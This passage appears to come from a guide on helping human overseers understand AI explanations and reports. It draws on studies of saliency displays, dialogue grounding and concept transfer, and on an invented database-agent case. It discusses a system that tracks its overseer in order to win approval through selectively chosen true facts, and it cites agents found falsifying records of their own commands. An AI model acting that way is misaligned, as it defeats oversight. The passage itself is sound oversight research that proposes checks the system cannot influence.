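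The proposal included no tests on readers, and the interviews give some reason for caution. The participant who was confused by the two orders of importance had seen one explanation for Alex and one for everybody, and the proposal recommends pairing explanations that differ in level of detail in this way. The charts needed a sentence saying that an input can matter a lot for one applicant and little for most others. A bank that shows two explanations together should say what each one explains.

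### When the display causes the misreading

A reader can also misjudge what an explanation does show. Many explanations of text models shade each word according to its importance to the model. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 shaded sentences from online reviews and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each had been to the model. The researchers had assigned the shades at random, so the words themselves carried no information about importance.

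Colour had by far the largest effect on people's ratings, as it should. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. People gave lower ratings to words in long sentences and higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words. Their ratings rose gradually as they worked through the sentences. One person gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter.

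If a bank's model reads applicants' letters, "mortgage" could look more important than "debt" when both are highlighted in the same shade of red, because it is the longer word. The effect of word length appeared again in a German study and in another that used real importance scores. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) also found effects of word length and viewing order in Wikipedia texts.

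Schuff and colleagues tested two corrections with 60 new participants. One replaced the colours with a bar above each word. The bars all had the same width and a scale from 0 to 1, so longer words no longer got a larger patch of colour, and the effect of word length disappeared. For the other correction, they kept the colours but used ratings from the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made those words lighter or darker. This stopped the upward drift in ratings but left a different, equally distorting effect of word length. Most of the other distortions remained with both corrections.

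Bars are safer for an overseer because they still show the score the software calculated. An adjusted colour is deliberately wrong by the amount the average reader is expected to misjudge it, so it will mislead a reader who doesn't share that bias.

### Writing a scope note

A bank can apply much of this without a chatbot by putting a short scope note beside the explanation. The note should state the mistake, explain why it is wrong, and point to something that answers the reader's question. Describing the chart isn't enough, because the baseline groups had a description and it didn't keep them from making the mistake.

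The evidence for such a note is indirect. Xuan and colleagues stated the limits in conversation, in reply to people's questions, and didn't test a written note that named a mistake. The refutation studies tested written texts, but on beliefs about science. The bank should therefore give the note to a randomly chosen half of its officers and compare the two halves' answers on a scope test.

Each note should deal with one mistake, ideally the most common one in the bank's scope test. A list of everything importance scores can't show would be so long that few officers would read it. The example below is for an officer reviewing a refusal in which income has a negative importance score.

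| Part of the note | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the explanation shows, including what it compares the case with | These scores show how far each detail pushed this applicant's result up or down, compared with an average applicant. |
| Mistake | The conclusion that readers wrongly draw, in their own words | A negative score for income is easy to read as "a higher income would have helped". |
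| Rebuttal | A plain statement that the explanation doesn't support it | The scores can't tell you that. |
| Reason | The fact about how the software works that creates the limit | The software looked only at his present income. It never tried a different one. |
| Replacement | Where to find the answer | To see what a different income would do, open the income curve. |
| Limit of the replacement | The most likely misreading of the second explanation | The curve changes income alone. If his debts would change too, run the model again with both changes. |

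## Letting overseer and system check their understanding in dialogue

A scope note can correct only the mistakes its writer expected. In the invented database case, nobody would have written a note for Ana about the word "stale", because nobody knew the agent used it differently from her team. People catch such mistakes in conversation by asking what the other person meant, repeating it in their own words, and letting the other person confirm or correct it. A system that can converse could do the same with its overseer.

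### Saying it back

Suppose Ana has read "Removed 412 stale records. Ready to move" but hasn't approved the move. She writes, "So you deleted old copies, and every customer still has a current record?" The agent compares this with its log and replies, "No. I deleted every record unchanged for 18 months. I didn't check whether a newer one existed." Ana explains that her team calls a record stale only if a newer one has replaced it. The agent restates her rule: "Then I should restore all 412 and delete only those with a newer record for the same customer. If a customer has only one record, I should keep it even if it's old." Ana confirms, and the agent restores the records from the backup.

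For Clark and Brennan, a contribution is completed by evidence that it has been understood. Ana's restatement provides that evidence, and the agent's correction repairs the misunderstanding. Then the roles reverse, because Ana also needs evidence that the agent has understood her. If it had only replied "Understood", she wouldn't know what it would do with a customer who has one old record.

Ana's restatement exposed the difference because it avoided the agent's word and named a consequence, that every customer still has a record. If she had asked, "So you removed the stale records?", the agent could truthfully have said yes. The agent also has to check her restatement against its log, because a language model can produce a plausible "yes" without looking anything up, which would make Ana more confident for no good reason. It should show her the command it ran along with its answer.

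### Monitoring and scaffolding

*Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) draws on work by Rohlfing and others, who treat explanation as something both parties build. Each party *monitors* what the other understands, for instance by asking questions that reveal gaps. Each also *scaffolds*, which means adjusting their help to what monitoring shows and withdrawing it once the other can manage alone. Ana was scaffolding the agent when she explained her team's use of "stale".

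On this account, the parties also work out what needs explaining as they talk. Ana began by asking what the agent had deleted, and ended up needing to know what would happen to customers with only one record. But the parties start with familiar roles, because explaining is a social practice. The explainer usually knows more, and the listener is under some pressure to show that she has understood. These roles suit a pupil better than an overseer, because that pressure can become pressure to agree with the system she has to judge.

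The account describes the explainer's task as reducing a gap:

$$\Delta\big(G(t),\; M(C(t))\big)$$

*C(t)* is what the listener understands at time *t*. The explainer can't observe this directly, so he estimates it from what she says and does, and *M(C(t))* is that estimate. *G(t)* is what he wants her to understand, and Δ is the difference between *G(t)* and *M(C(t))*.

The explainer sets the goal for what the listener should understand and also estimates what she does understand, so the two can match while she is still wrong. The agent may take Ana's "OK" as a sign that she has understood when she hasn't. Or the agent may have a false account of its own work, which makes its goal wrong, and the better it scaffolds, the more thoroughly Ana will learn the error.

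This is more a research framework than a tested method, and researchers know little about which kinds of scaffolding help in explanations. Evidence suggests that monitoring helps people work together. Clark and Krych found that pairs who could not monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors as pairs who could.

### An expert posing as software

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, tested whether conversation helps people understand AI explanations. They recruited 120 students and staff at a university in Singapore who had not been involved in research on explaining AI. Participants saw five pictures and the labels from three image classifiers, which were the same for all three. They had to choose the classifier that would do best on new pictures, and only the explanations could help them. On a standard test, the classifiers were right 84.1%, 71.6%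 and 56.5% of the time.

Each participant saw explanations from either LIME, which outlined the parts of the picture that mattered, or Grad-CAM, which showed them as a heatmap. Half then asked questions to what they believed was a chatbot, but human experts wrote the answers. The other half spent 15 minutes reading the explanation and its accompanying text. Everyone then repeated the first test.

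| Explanation and activity | Correct choices, before and after | Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | Trust in the explanation method, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% → 53% | 4.03 → 5.30 | 4.15 → 4.92 |
| LIME, reading | 37% → 40% | 4.57 → 4.60 | 4.37 → 4.36 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% → 92% | 4.17 → 5.43 | 4.40 → 5.19 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% → 79% | 4.07 → 4.40 | 4.22 → 4.42 |

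For both kinds of explanation, conversation improved accuracy by about 12 percentage points more than reading did. But the people who talked to an expert also got information the readers didn't. A third group that read someone else's conversation would have shown how much of the gain came from being able to ask questions.

The researchers also chose pictures where the better classifiers had more sensible explanations. A participant could therefore do well by picking the classifier that highlighted the animal instead of the background. That rule would fail with a poor model whose explanations look sensible. The study also did not test whether people's increased trust was misplaced.

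The conversations revealed misreadings that the test had missed. Several people thought Grad-CAM's heatmap showed real heat. One asked how the software could measure it, "if these are pictures". Someone who believed this could still choose the right classifier, because the best heatmaps covered the animal. Other participants mistook the explanation method for the classifier. Zhang and colleagues say they often failed to anticipate participants' questions.

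Only 16 of the 397 questions participants asked were about reading the diagrams, which the researchers take as a sign that the diagrams were fairly easy to understand. But people who wrongly think they understand a diagram have no reason to ask about it. An explainer that only answers questions will miss their mistakes, so it should also ask people what they think the diagram shows.

Later evidence comes from the Explanation Navigator, which helped people recognise a chart's limits, though not by asking them what they had understood.

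### Whether language models do their share

Human experts ask questions when they aren't sure they have understood. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) examined whether language models do too. The researchers took 100 conversations of each of three kinds. For each message the expert had written, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. The table shows the share of messages that did each thing, first for the human experts and then for GPT-3.5.

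| Conversation | Asked for more information | Only acknowledged | Clarified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% / 10.8% | 12.9% / 1.1% | 3.1% / 0% |
| Teaching English | 12.0% / 11.6% | 16.6% / 5.7% | 3.8% / 0.6% |
| Persuading people to donate | 8.2% / 1.7% | 6.1% / 1.8% | 0.3% / 0% |

Shaikh and colleagues say that the model was 77.5% less likely than people to do these things. The rates in the table give about 73%, which is still a large gap. They count restating as a kind of clarification, so they give no separate figure for it.

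They traced part of the problem to training. As they trained an open model to write the kind of answer preferred over an alternative, its use of these acts matched people's less and less. In one widely used set of preference data, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions made it ask too many. In the emotional support conversations, its follow-up questions rose to 42.3% of messages, well above the human rate, and often came where a human supporter would not have asked.

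*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed logs of people using ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%. In a comparison dataset where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in only 2% of turns. The tasks were not the same, but the gap between users and models may be due more to how much users had to clear up than to the models clarifying less than a human assistant would have.

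The result for follow-up questions is clearer. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. The models instead gave more than the user had requested in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants.

Misunderstandings also came in clusters. In the ChatGPT logs, users tried to fix a problem in 12% of their first turns after the opening request. After one such turn, the chance that they would do so in the next was 30%. An early failure may cause later ones, but a difficult request could also cause both.

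Shaikh and colleagues then built a benchmark of about 1,700 requests, some of which called for a question before an answer. Models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed, but only 2% of the time when one was. A small model reached 54% when separate software predicted which requests would cause trouble and prompted it to ask. Newer models may well ask more often. These tests measure whether a model checks what the user means, but an overseer also needs a system that checks what she has understood.

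### Working together on a puzzle

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied both directions. Forty people in the UK each worked with GPT-4.1 by text chat. One partner, the helper, saw a pattern of four pieces and told the other, the worker, how to build it from a set of 24 similar pieces. The human was the helper in half of the pairs and the worker in the rest. In half of the pairs, the helper also received snapshots of the worker's board. After a practice round, each pair did four puzzles that reused the same pieces.

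Pairs completed more puzzles correctly when the helper could see the board. People who work together usually make fewer errors over time, but neither group's errors fell significantly over the four puzzles. In earlier studies, human pairs who couldn't share a view made up for it by checking more. The pairs in this study clarified and corrected less, and mostly accepted what their partner said.

The transcripts suggest why. One person who had placed a piece asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next instruction, when it could have asked the person to describe the board. In another session, the human told the model to rotate a piece it had placed, then had to repeat the instruction when the same piece came up in the next puzzle.

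Poelitz and colleagues stress that their findings apply to GPT-4.1 and may not hold for other models. The study had ten people in each combination of role and view, so it could also have missed a modest improvement. Still, the benefit of a shared view suggests a simple way to help overseers. If Ana could see the deleted records beside the chat, she would depend less on the agent's description of them.

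People may also do less than their share of the checking. Poelitz and colleagues cite work by Corti and Gillespie, who found that people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they thought they were dealing with an AI. An overseer may therefore need an explicit instruction to restate what she has understood.

### When the system builds a picture of its overseer

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models should take more responsibility for being understood. In agentic interpretability, a model helps a person understand it over several turns, without waiting for her to ask. To do this, it keeps track of what she knows and where she seems confused. This can be as simple as remembering that she has never heard of a term, or it can involve an explicit map of what she has and hasn't understood. In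 Ana's case, the agent might recall that her team has been dealing with duplicates since the spring and warn her that "stale" here doesn't mean "duplicate".

The proposal is an argument illustrated by hypothetical examples, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to evaluate. Each person's replies shape the explanation, so no two people receive the same one.

The idea itself also poses a problem, because a system that tracks what Ana understands can predict what she is likely to overlook and which reasons she will find convincing, and can use this to win her approval. If training rewards conversations that end in approval, the system may learn to do this without intending to. It doesn't have to lie either, since it can choose which true facts to mention. Shaikh and colleagues warn in both papers that the skills used to build common ground can serve manipulation, and one of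 the three kinds of conversation they studied was persuasion.

Kim and colleagues come close to raising this objection when they say that a model's picture of its user may affect its behaviour "in subtle and undesired ways". Their main reply, however, concerns models that deceive. They argue that most advanced models don't yet deceive people severely and consistently, so now is the time to learn from these models. When deception is a real possibility and the stakes are high, they recommend inspecting a model's internal workings instead.

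They also suggest combining the two in "open-model surgery", where researchers would question a model while altering parts of its internals, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with the effects of each change. Even without these changes, they argue, long questioning would give it many chances to contradict itself.

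This reply is only partly convincing. A system that persuades by selecting true facts has no false story to keep consistent, and a bank's credit officer can't intervene on a model's internals. The claim that models are mostly cooperative also looks weaker than it did in 2025, now that METR has found agents falsifying records of their own commands. Kim and colleagues suggest asking the model for a summary at the end of the conversation, so that people can compare it with what they understood. That would help with honest misunderstandings, but a system trying to persuade them could slant the summary too.

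The overseer therefore needs a check that the system can't influence. Before Ana approves the move, a colleague could pick ten customer records at random from the backup. Ana could write down which of them she thinks the agent has deleted, without letting the agent see her answers, and the colleague would compare them with a log that the agent can't edit. This would show whether she understood what the agent did, regardless of what she and the agent had agreed in the chat.

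To test whether dialogue persuades overseers more than it informs them, an investigator can plant errors in some of the outputs, then let a random half of the overseers question the system and give the other half only its report. Suppose overseers with only the report approve 80% of the sound outputs and 30% of the faulty ones. If those who question the system approve 90% of the sound outputs and 15% of the faulty ones, dialogue is helping. If they approve 90% and 45%, dialogue is making them more willing to approve any output, sound or faulty.

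### Signs of agreement without understanding

Few organisations can run such an experiment often, but they can look through transcripts for warning signs:

- **The overseer has adopted the system's words.** In the puzzle study, people began to use the model's identification numbers for the pieces, as in "put ID0 on 0,0". That was safe because each number referred to one piece. If Ana starts saying "stale" because the agent does, she may still mean something else by it.
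- **Questions stop but corrections continue.** When GPT-4.1 was the worker and the helper could see the board, it asked for fewer clarifications from puzzle to puzzle, which looks like growing understanding. But its human partners still had to correct it often.
- **The same correction comes up again.** If Ana has to explain her team's rule again the next week, the agent's "Understood" meant little.
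- **The system acknowledges without showing anything.** "Great, that's clear" could follow any message. A useful reply says what the system will now do differently.
- **Two overseers come away with different accounts.** If Ana and Ben question the agent separately about the same job and then describe it differently, at least one of them has misunderstood, even if the agent told both that they were right.

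An overseer can also test whether the system's agreement is reliable by sometimes deliberately misstating its explanation. Ana might say, "So you only deleted customers who had closed their accounts?" If the agent accepts false restatements as readily as true ones, she can't rely on its agreement to check her understanding.

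## Supplying the knowledge that overseer or system lacks

Ana and the database agent could clear up what "stale" meant because, between them, they had the information they needed. But suppose a legal dispute requires the company to keep some of the records that the agent deleted, and neither of them knows. They could restate each other's messages perfectly and still destroy evidence. Someone else has to tell Ana or the agent about the dispute. An overseer may also lack a concept that the model uses, in which case better wording may not help her.

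### What colleagues did with earlier advice

An explanation of a model's advice leaves out anything the model didn't take into account. A salesperson can see which inputs led an AI to recommend a price of $100 without learning that the client's budget has just been cut. *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) proposes filling this gap with *social transparency*, a record of which colleagues received the AI's earlier advice, what they did with it, when, and why.

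The researchers settled on these four items in workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies. They then interviewed 29 people who had used, designed or developed AI systems, eight of them salespeople. Each participant played a salesperson quoting a price for software. After seeing the AI's recommendation of $100 and the inputs behind it, participants named their own price and rated their confidence out of 10. The researchers then showed them how many teammates had sold at the recommended price, and then records from three colleagues, including a director who had sold below cost to keep a customer.

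After reading the records, 26 of the 29 participants lowered their price. The average fell from $110.70 to $73.80, while average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3. Some participants said they had become more confident in themselves but trusted the AI less.

These figures show that the records influenced participants, but not that participants made better decisions. The sale was invented, so there was no correct price, and the study had no comparison group. Participants' prices also moved much closer together, with the standard deviation falling from $57.20 to $15.80. They may all have learned something useful or may have copied the director. One participant said that the director's discount gave them permission to do the same, and others worried about groupthink. Ehsan and colleagues describe their findings as a first step rather than an evaluation.

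Participants ranked what colleagues had done as the most useful item, just ahead of why they had done it. They ranked who had done it and when much lower. It helps that names ranked low, because showing them reduces privacy the most. Some participants feared that managers would use the records for surveillance, and several suggested showing a colleague's general profile instead of a name.

A company can add such a record without changing the model, as *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) points out. In Ana's case, an entry could say that a colleague had stopped a similar clean-up in March because of the legal dispute. But whoever writes the entry gains little from it. One participant who worked with cancer doctors said it was hard to get them to give a system feedback because they had so little time. Entries can also mislead after a model update, so each should show which model version it concerns.

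### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Colleagues can't supply a concept that none of them has. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev et al. (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They then tried to teach the concepts to four of the world's best players.

They found candidates by comparing the moves AlphaZero planned with those it considered and rejected:

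1. Collect positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagree about the best move.
2. For each position, take the sequence of moves that AlphaZero prefers and several that it rates lower.
3. Record the activity inside its neural network, which is a long list of numbers, after each move in each sequence.
4. Search for a pattern in those numbers that is consistently at least as strong in the preferred sequence as in the others.

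In its simplest form, with one preferred and one rejected sequence, the search solves

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

Here *v* is the pattern, and *z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup>* and *z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup>* are the network's activity after *t* moves of the preferred and rejected sequences, which have length *T*. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v* pushes most entries to zero, which removes irrelevant information. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

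Many concepts found this way apply to a single position or match ideas that players already have. To find the useful ones, the researchers tested whether they could teach each concept to a "student", an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained this way improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

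The researchers then kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both tests.

The grandmasters first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves for those puzzles before attempting new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper reports percentages, from which the numbers of puzzles can be calculated.

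| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. But the fourth player gained only one puzzle, and scores would also have risen if the new puzzles were easier. Some of the student programs had studied random AlphaZero games for comparison, but none of the grandmasters did. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), uses "suggest" to describe the evidence for improvement, where the earlier version used "show".

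One correct prediction is weak evidence that an overseer understands what a model is doing, as one player's results illustrate. Before studying, the player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space on the board above extra pieces. In a later puzzle on the same concept, the player rejected AlphaZero's move because the opponent could try to keep an extra pawn. The player apparently hadn't learned the concept, even though the first answer was correct.

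A bank could teach credit officers in the same way, by showing them pairs of similar applications that the model treats differently and then testing the officers on new pairs. But AlphaZero's unusual moves were probably good, whereas a lending model's unusual pattern may come from a fault in its data. An officer therefore needs to recognise where the model uses the pattern without using it in her own decisions. She also has to be able to learn the concept. Schut and colleagues chose elite players partly because they were the most likely to be able to learn from examples alone.

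### New words for unfamiliar concepts

Once an overseer has learned a concept from examples, she still needs a way to refer to it. In one puzzle, most players would use a rook to keep attacking the enemy king, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept behind this move as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and say that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

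Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and models need new shared words, or *neologisms*. Their premise is that models divide up the world differently from people, even where both seem to have the same concept. For example, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a neural network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Readers may assume from the familiar name that the unit responds to whatever people mean by sentiment. A new name, such as "sentiment<sub>M</sub>" with an M for machine, would remind them that the model's concept probably differs from theirs.

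To be useful, a new word also has to be general enough that people have occasion to use it and specific enough to convey more than a vague idea. A good one can combine with other words, so an overseer could ask for "less sentiment<sub>M</sub>" without describing the concept each time.

As a demonstration, the researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. A third stood for a good response by the model's own standards, so that people could study those standards.

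One objection is that people can describe any concept in existing words, with enough of them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true but reply that long descriptions slow communication and are hard to combine. Another objection is that models will come to share our concepts as they improve. The researchers think the reverse is more likely, since a model that surpasses people will have more concepts that people lack.

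The argument is stronger for control than for understanding. If a model gives short answers when a prompt contains a new word, the word works as an instruction. But people reading the word may not know what else the model associates with it, and the paper acknowledges that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it. To understand the word, an overseer would need examples of where it applies and where it doesn't, followed by a test on new cases.

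When the concept is simple, an ordinary phrase is enough. The database agent could report "412 records unchanged for 18 months" instead of coining a term that overseers would have to learn. A new term is worthwhile only when no short phrase is accurate and overseers will encounter the concept often.

### Explaining only what the reader doesn't know

A system may also lack knowledge about its overseer. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot that has put a birthday cake on the patio. When its owner asks why, the robot could truthfully answer that the cake has to stay cool, but she already knows that and wants to know why it isn't in the fridge.

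Spillner and colleagues call the knowledge or beliefs that two parties don't share their *uncommon ground*. If an AI's decision surprises a user, its reasoning must include at least one fact or rule that she doesn't know or doesn't accept. When a robot puts a cake on the patio, for example, its owner may not know that the cake is too big for the fridge, or that it is cold outside. If she knows both but thinks a patio is no place for a cake, she should correct the robot instead of learning from it.

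The robot can't inspect her beliefs, so it has to estimate which fact or rule is missing. The model divides its knowledge into four parts:

- the current situation, such as the temperature outside
- general rules, such as that large items don't fit in the fridge
- the user, including her abilities, preferences and present activity
- earlier exchanges with her

The last two provide evidence about the first two. If the owner mentioned this morning that the cake was huge, the robot can assume she knows about its size. It should then explain the fact or rule it has least reason to think she shares, which may be the temperature.

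This would help with some misreadings. If nothing in the agent's earlier exchanges with Ana mentions the 18-month rule, the agent should put that rule at the top of its report. But Spillner and colleagues designed the model for users who ask a question because something surprised them. Ana thought she understood the report, so she wasn't surprised. For an overseer, the system would have to check for missing knowledge before every report, whether or not she asked for an explanation.

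The approach also assumes that the system reasons from a list of explicit facts and rules. Spillner and colleagues think it could extend to machine learning, but a language model has no such list. It would have to produce one, and the list might not match what determined its output.

### Learning about the overseer from her screen

A few conversations reveal little of what an overseer knows. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) propose collecting much more evidence by observing what people do on their computers. Their software turns screenshots and other records into written statements about the user, each with a confidence score. From a wedding invitation, it might infer with full confidence that the user is invited, and with a confidence of 0.4 that he needs to buy or rent a suit. It revises these statements as it processes more records,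 and some expire faster than others.

The researchers had 18 people judge statements that the software had inferred from their email. On average, 76% of the statements were accurate, and all of those with the highest confidence score were accurate. Five other people spent five days using an assistant built on the software, and two asked to keep it.

These results concern statements about people's lives and work in general. An overseer's system would need to determine whether she understands a particular fact, which is harder to observe. A screenshot can show that Ana opened the data-retention policy, but not whether she read or understood it.

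The privacy risk is high, because the software may record everything on the screen, including messages from colleagues who never agreed to it. The researchers added a filter that removes information the user wouldn't expect the software to record, and users can edit or delete its statements. They say all data stay on the user's device, though they ran the language model on secure servers. An employer would need to decide where the data go before installing such a system, and employees may find it hard to refuse.

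### What a group's words mean to its members

Some of the knowledge a system needs is specific to a group. Suppose Ana's team discusses by email whether to delete old records, and its most senior member writes "fine by me". Everyone on the team knows that she writes this when she hasn't read the proposal. An AI that doesn't know this may take her reply literally and wrongly summarise the discussion as "the team agreed".

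Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2026), in *How Much Can AI Understand?*, drew on two studies of experienced Wikipedia editors to identify what a reader needs in order to make sense of a discussion like this. In one study, editors read discussions without help, and in the other they used a prototype with features based on language models. The researchers found six kinds of information:

| Information | Where it is | Example from Ana's team |
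|---|---|---|
| Arguments | In the discussion | Old records slow the database down |
| Norms | In the discussion | "We keep records for seven years" |
| People | In the discussion | The names of those who replied |
| Context of the norms | Elsewhere in the group | The team has always made exceptions for test accounts |
| Context of the people | Elsewhere in the group | What the senior member means by "fine by me" |
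| Topic | Outside the group | How databases store deleted records |

The context of a norm may have three levels: what the rule states, how each team member understands it, and what the members eventually agree it means in practice. A system that has only the written rule lacks information about the exceptions the team makes. To take account of the people involved, the system would also need information about their experience, roles, relationships and even character, which few employees would want their employer's software to record.

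Cho and colleagues warn that a system without enough context will favour contributions it can easily process over those that matter most. It may also leave out minority views, so that a group acts on an agreement it never reached. A more selective summary leaves its readers less to do but makes them depend more on the system's judgement. They therefore recommend that the system only find and organise information, link everything to the original text, and leave the final interpretation to people. They are not certain that a system with all six kinds of information would understand a group well enough.

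### When the system is wrong about its reader

If a system explains something an overseer already knows, she reads an unnecessary sentence. But if it leaves out something she needs because it wrongly predicts that she knows it, nothing on the screen shows her that it is missing. This risk grows quickly with the number of omissions. If the system leaves out five facts and she has a 90% chance of knowing each, the chance that she lacks at least one is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%, assuming the errors are unrelated.

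Let *p* be the probability that she knows a fact, *c* the cost of reading it, and *L* the loss if she needs it and doesn't have it. Leaving it out makes sense only if

$$(1 - p)\,L < c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If missing a fact would be 100 times worse than reading an unneeded sentence, the system should be more than 99% sure the overseer already knows the fact before leaving it out. For an overseer approving the permanent deletion of customer data, the ratio is far higher. It is usually safer for the system to use its estimates of what she knows to decide what to put first, and to keep the rest one click away. The overseer should also be able to see and correct what the system assumes she knows.

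### Choosing a remedy

The key for sorting misreadings shows what kind of gap an investigator has found. The table lists a remedy for each gap, including those from earlier stages of the work. Both the key and the table start with unfaithful explanations.

| What the recordings and tests show | Remedy to try | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation conflicts with what the system did | Correct the explanation or remove it | Engineering work, and overseers may have no explanation in the meantime |
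| Overseer and system use a word differently | Replace the word with the rule behind it | Someone has to find every screen and report that uses the word |
| This type of explanation can't support the conclusion | Add a scope note and an explanation that answers the question | More to read, and a second explanation that people can misread |
| The overseer lacks a fact about the workplace | Show what colleagues did with earlier advice, and why | Colleagues' time and privacy, and pressure to follow them |
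| The overseer lacks a concept that the model uses | Teach it with examples, then name it | Experts' time, and some concepts may be out of reach |
| The system lacks a fact or rule | Write it into the system's instructions | Someone has to keep it up to date |
| The system doesn't know what this overseer knows | Ask her, and try a user model only if that fails | Privacy, and the risk of leaving out what she needs |
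| Misreadings differ from case to case | Let her question the system, and check the answers against logs | Her time, and the risk that the system persuades her |

Some gaps can be closed by informing either the overseer or the system. For example, the company could tell Ana about the legal dispute or give the agent a list of the customers involved. If software can apply the rule reliably, the system should have it, because an overseer may forget, but if the rule needs judgement or changes from day to day, the overseer should have it. Both should have the rule when a mistake would be irreversible.

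The investigator should also add up the time a remedy takes. If a bank's officers review 6,000 refusals a year and a second chart takes two minutes to read, they spend 200 hours a year reading it. If the chart prevents 60 wrong decisions a year, preventing each one takes three hours and 20 minutes of officers' time, which is probably worthwhile for a mortgage but may not be for a small overdraft.

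### Retesting with new readers and new cases

Officers who took the original test may do better the second time because they remember the questions or have realised that "cannot tell" is often right. The investigator should therefore hold back some overseers from the first round, then proceed as follows:

1. Write new cases that invite the same misreading, and prepare the answer key as for the first test.
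2. Randomly assign the new readers to the old explanation or the revised one, and give both groups the same cases.
3. Include cases where the conclusion that readers used to draw wrongly is correct. If the revised explanation makes people reject it there too, they have learned to distrust the explanation, not to read it.
4. Compare the misreading rates, the readers' decisions and the time they took.
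5. Record a few sessions with the revised explanation, because it may cause a misreading that no question in the test covers.
6. Test the same readers again after some weeks, using different cases.

If 60% of overseers misread the old explanation, the investigator needs about 42 overseers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%. For the same chance of detecting a fall to 45%, the investigator needs about 173 per group. A team with fewer overseers can give each of them several cases, but eight answers from one overseer give less information than one answer from each of eight overseers.

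Testing remedies that adapt to each overseer requires extra precautions. Two officers may see different explanations of the same case, so the investigator has to save what each of them saw and randomly assign officers to the adaptive system or a fixed explanation. The investigator should also separately examine results for officers the system has little information about, such as new employees, because they have the most to learn and the system is most likely to be wrong about what they already know.
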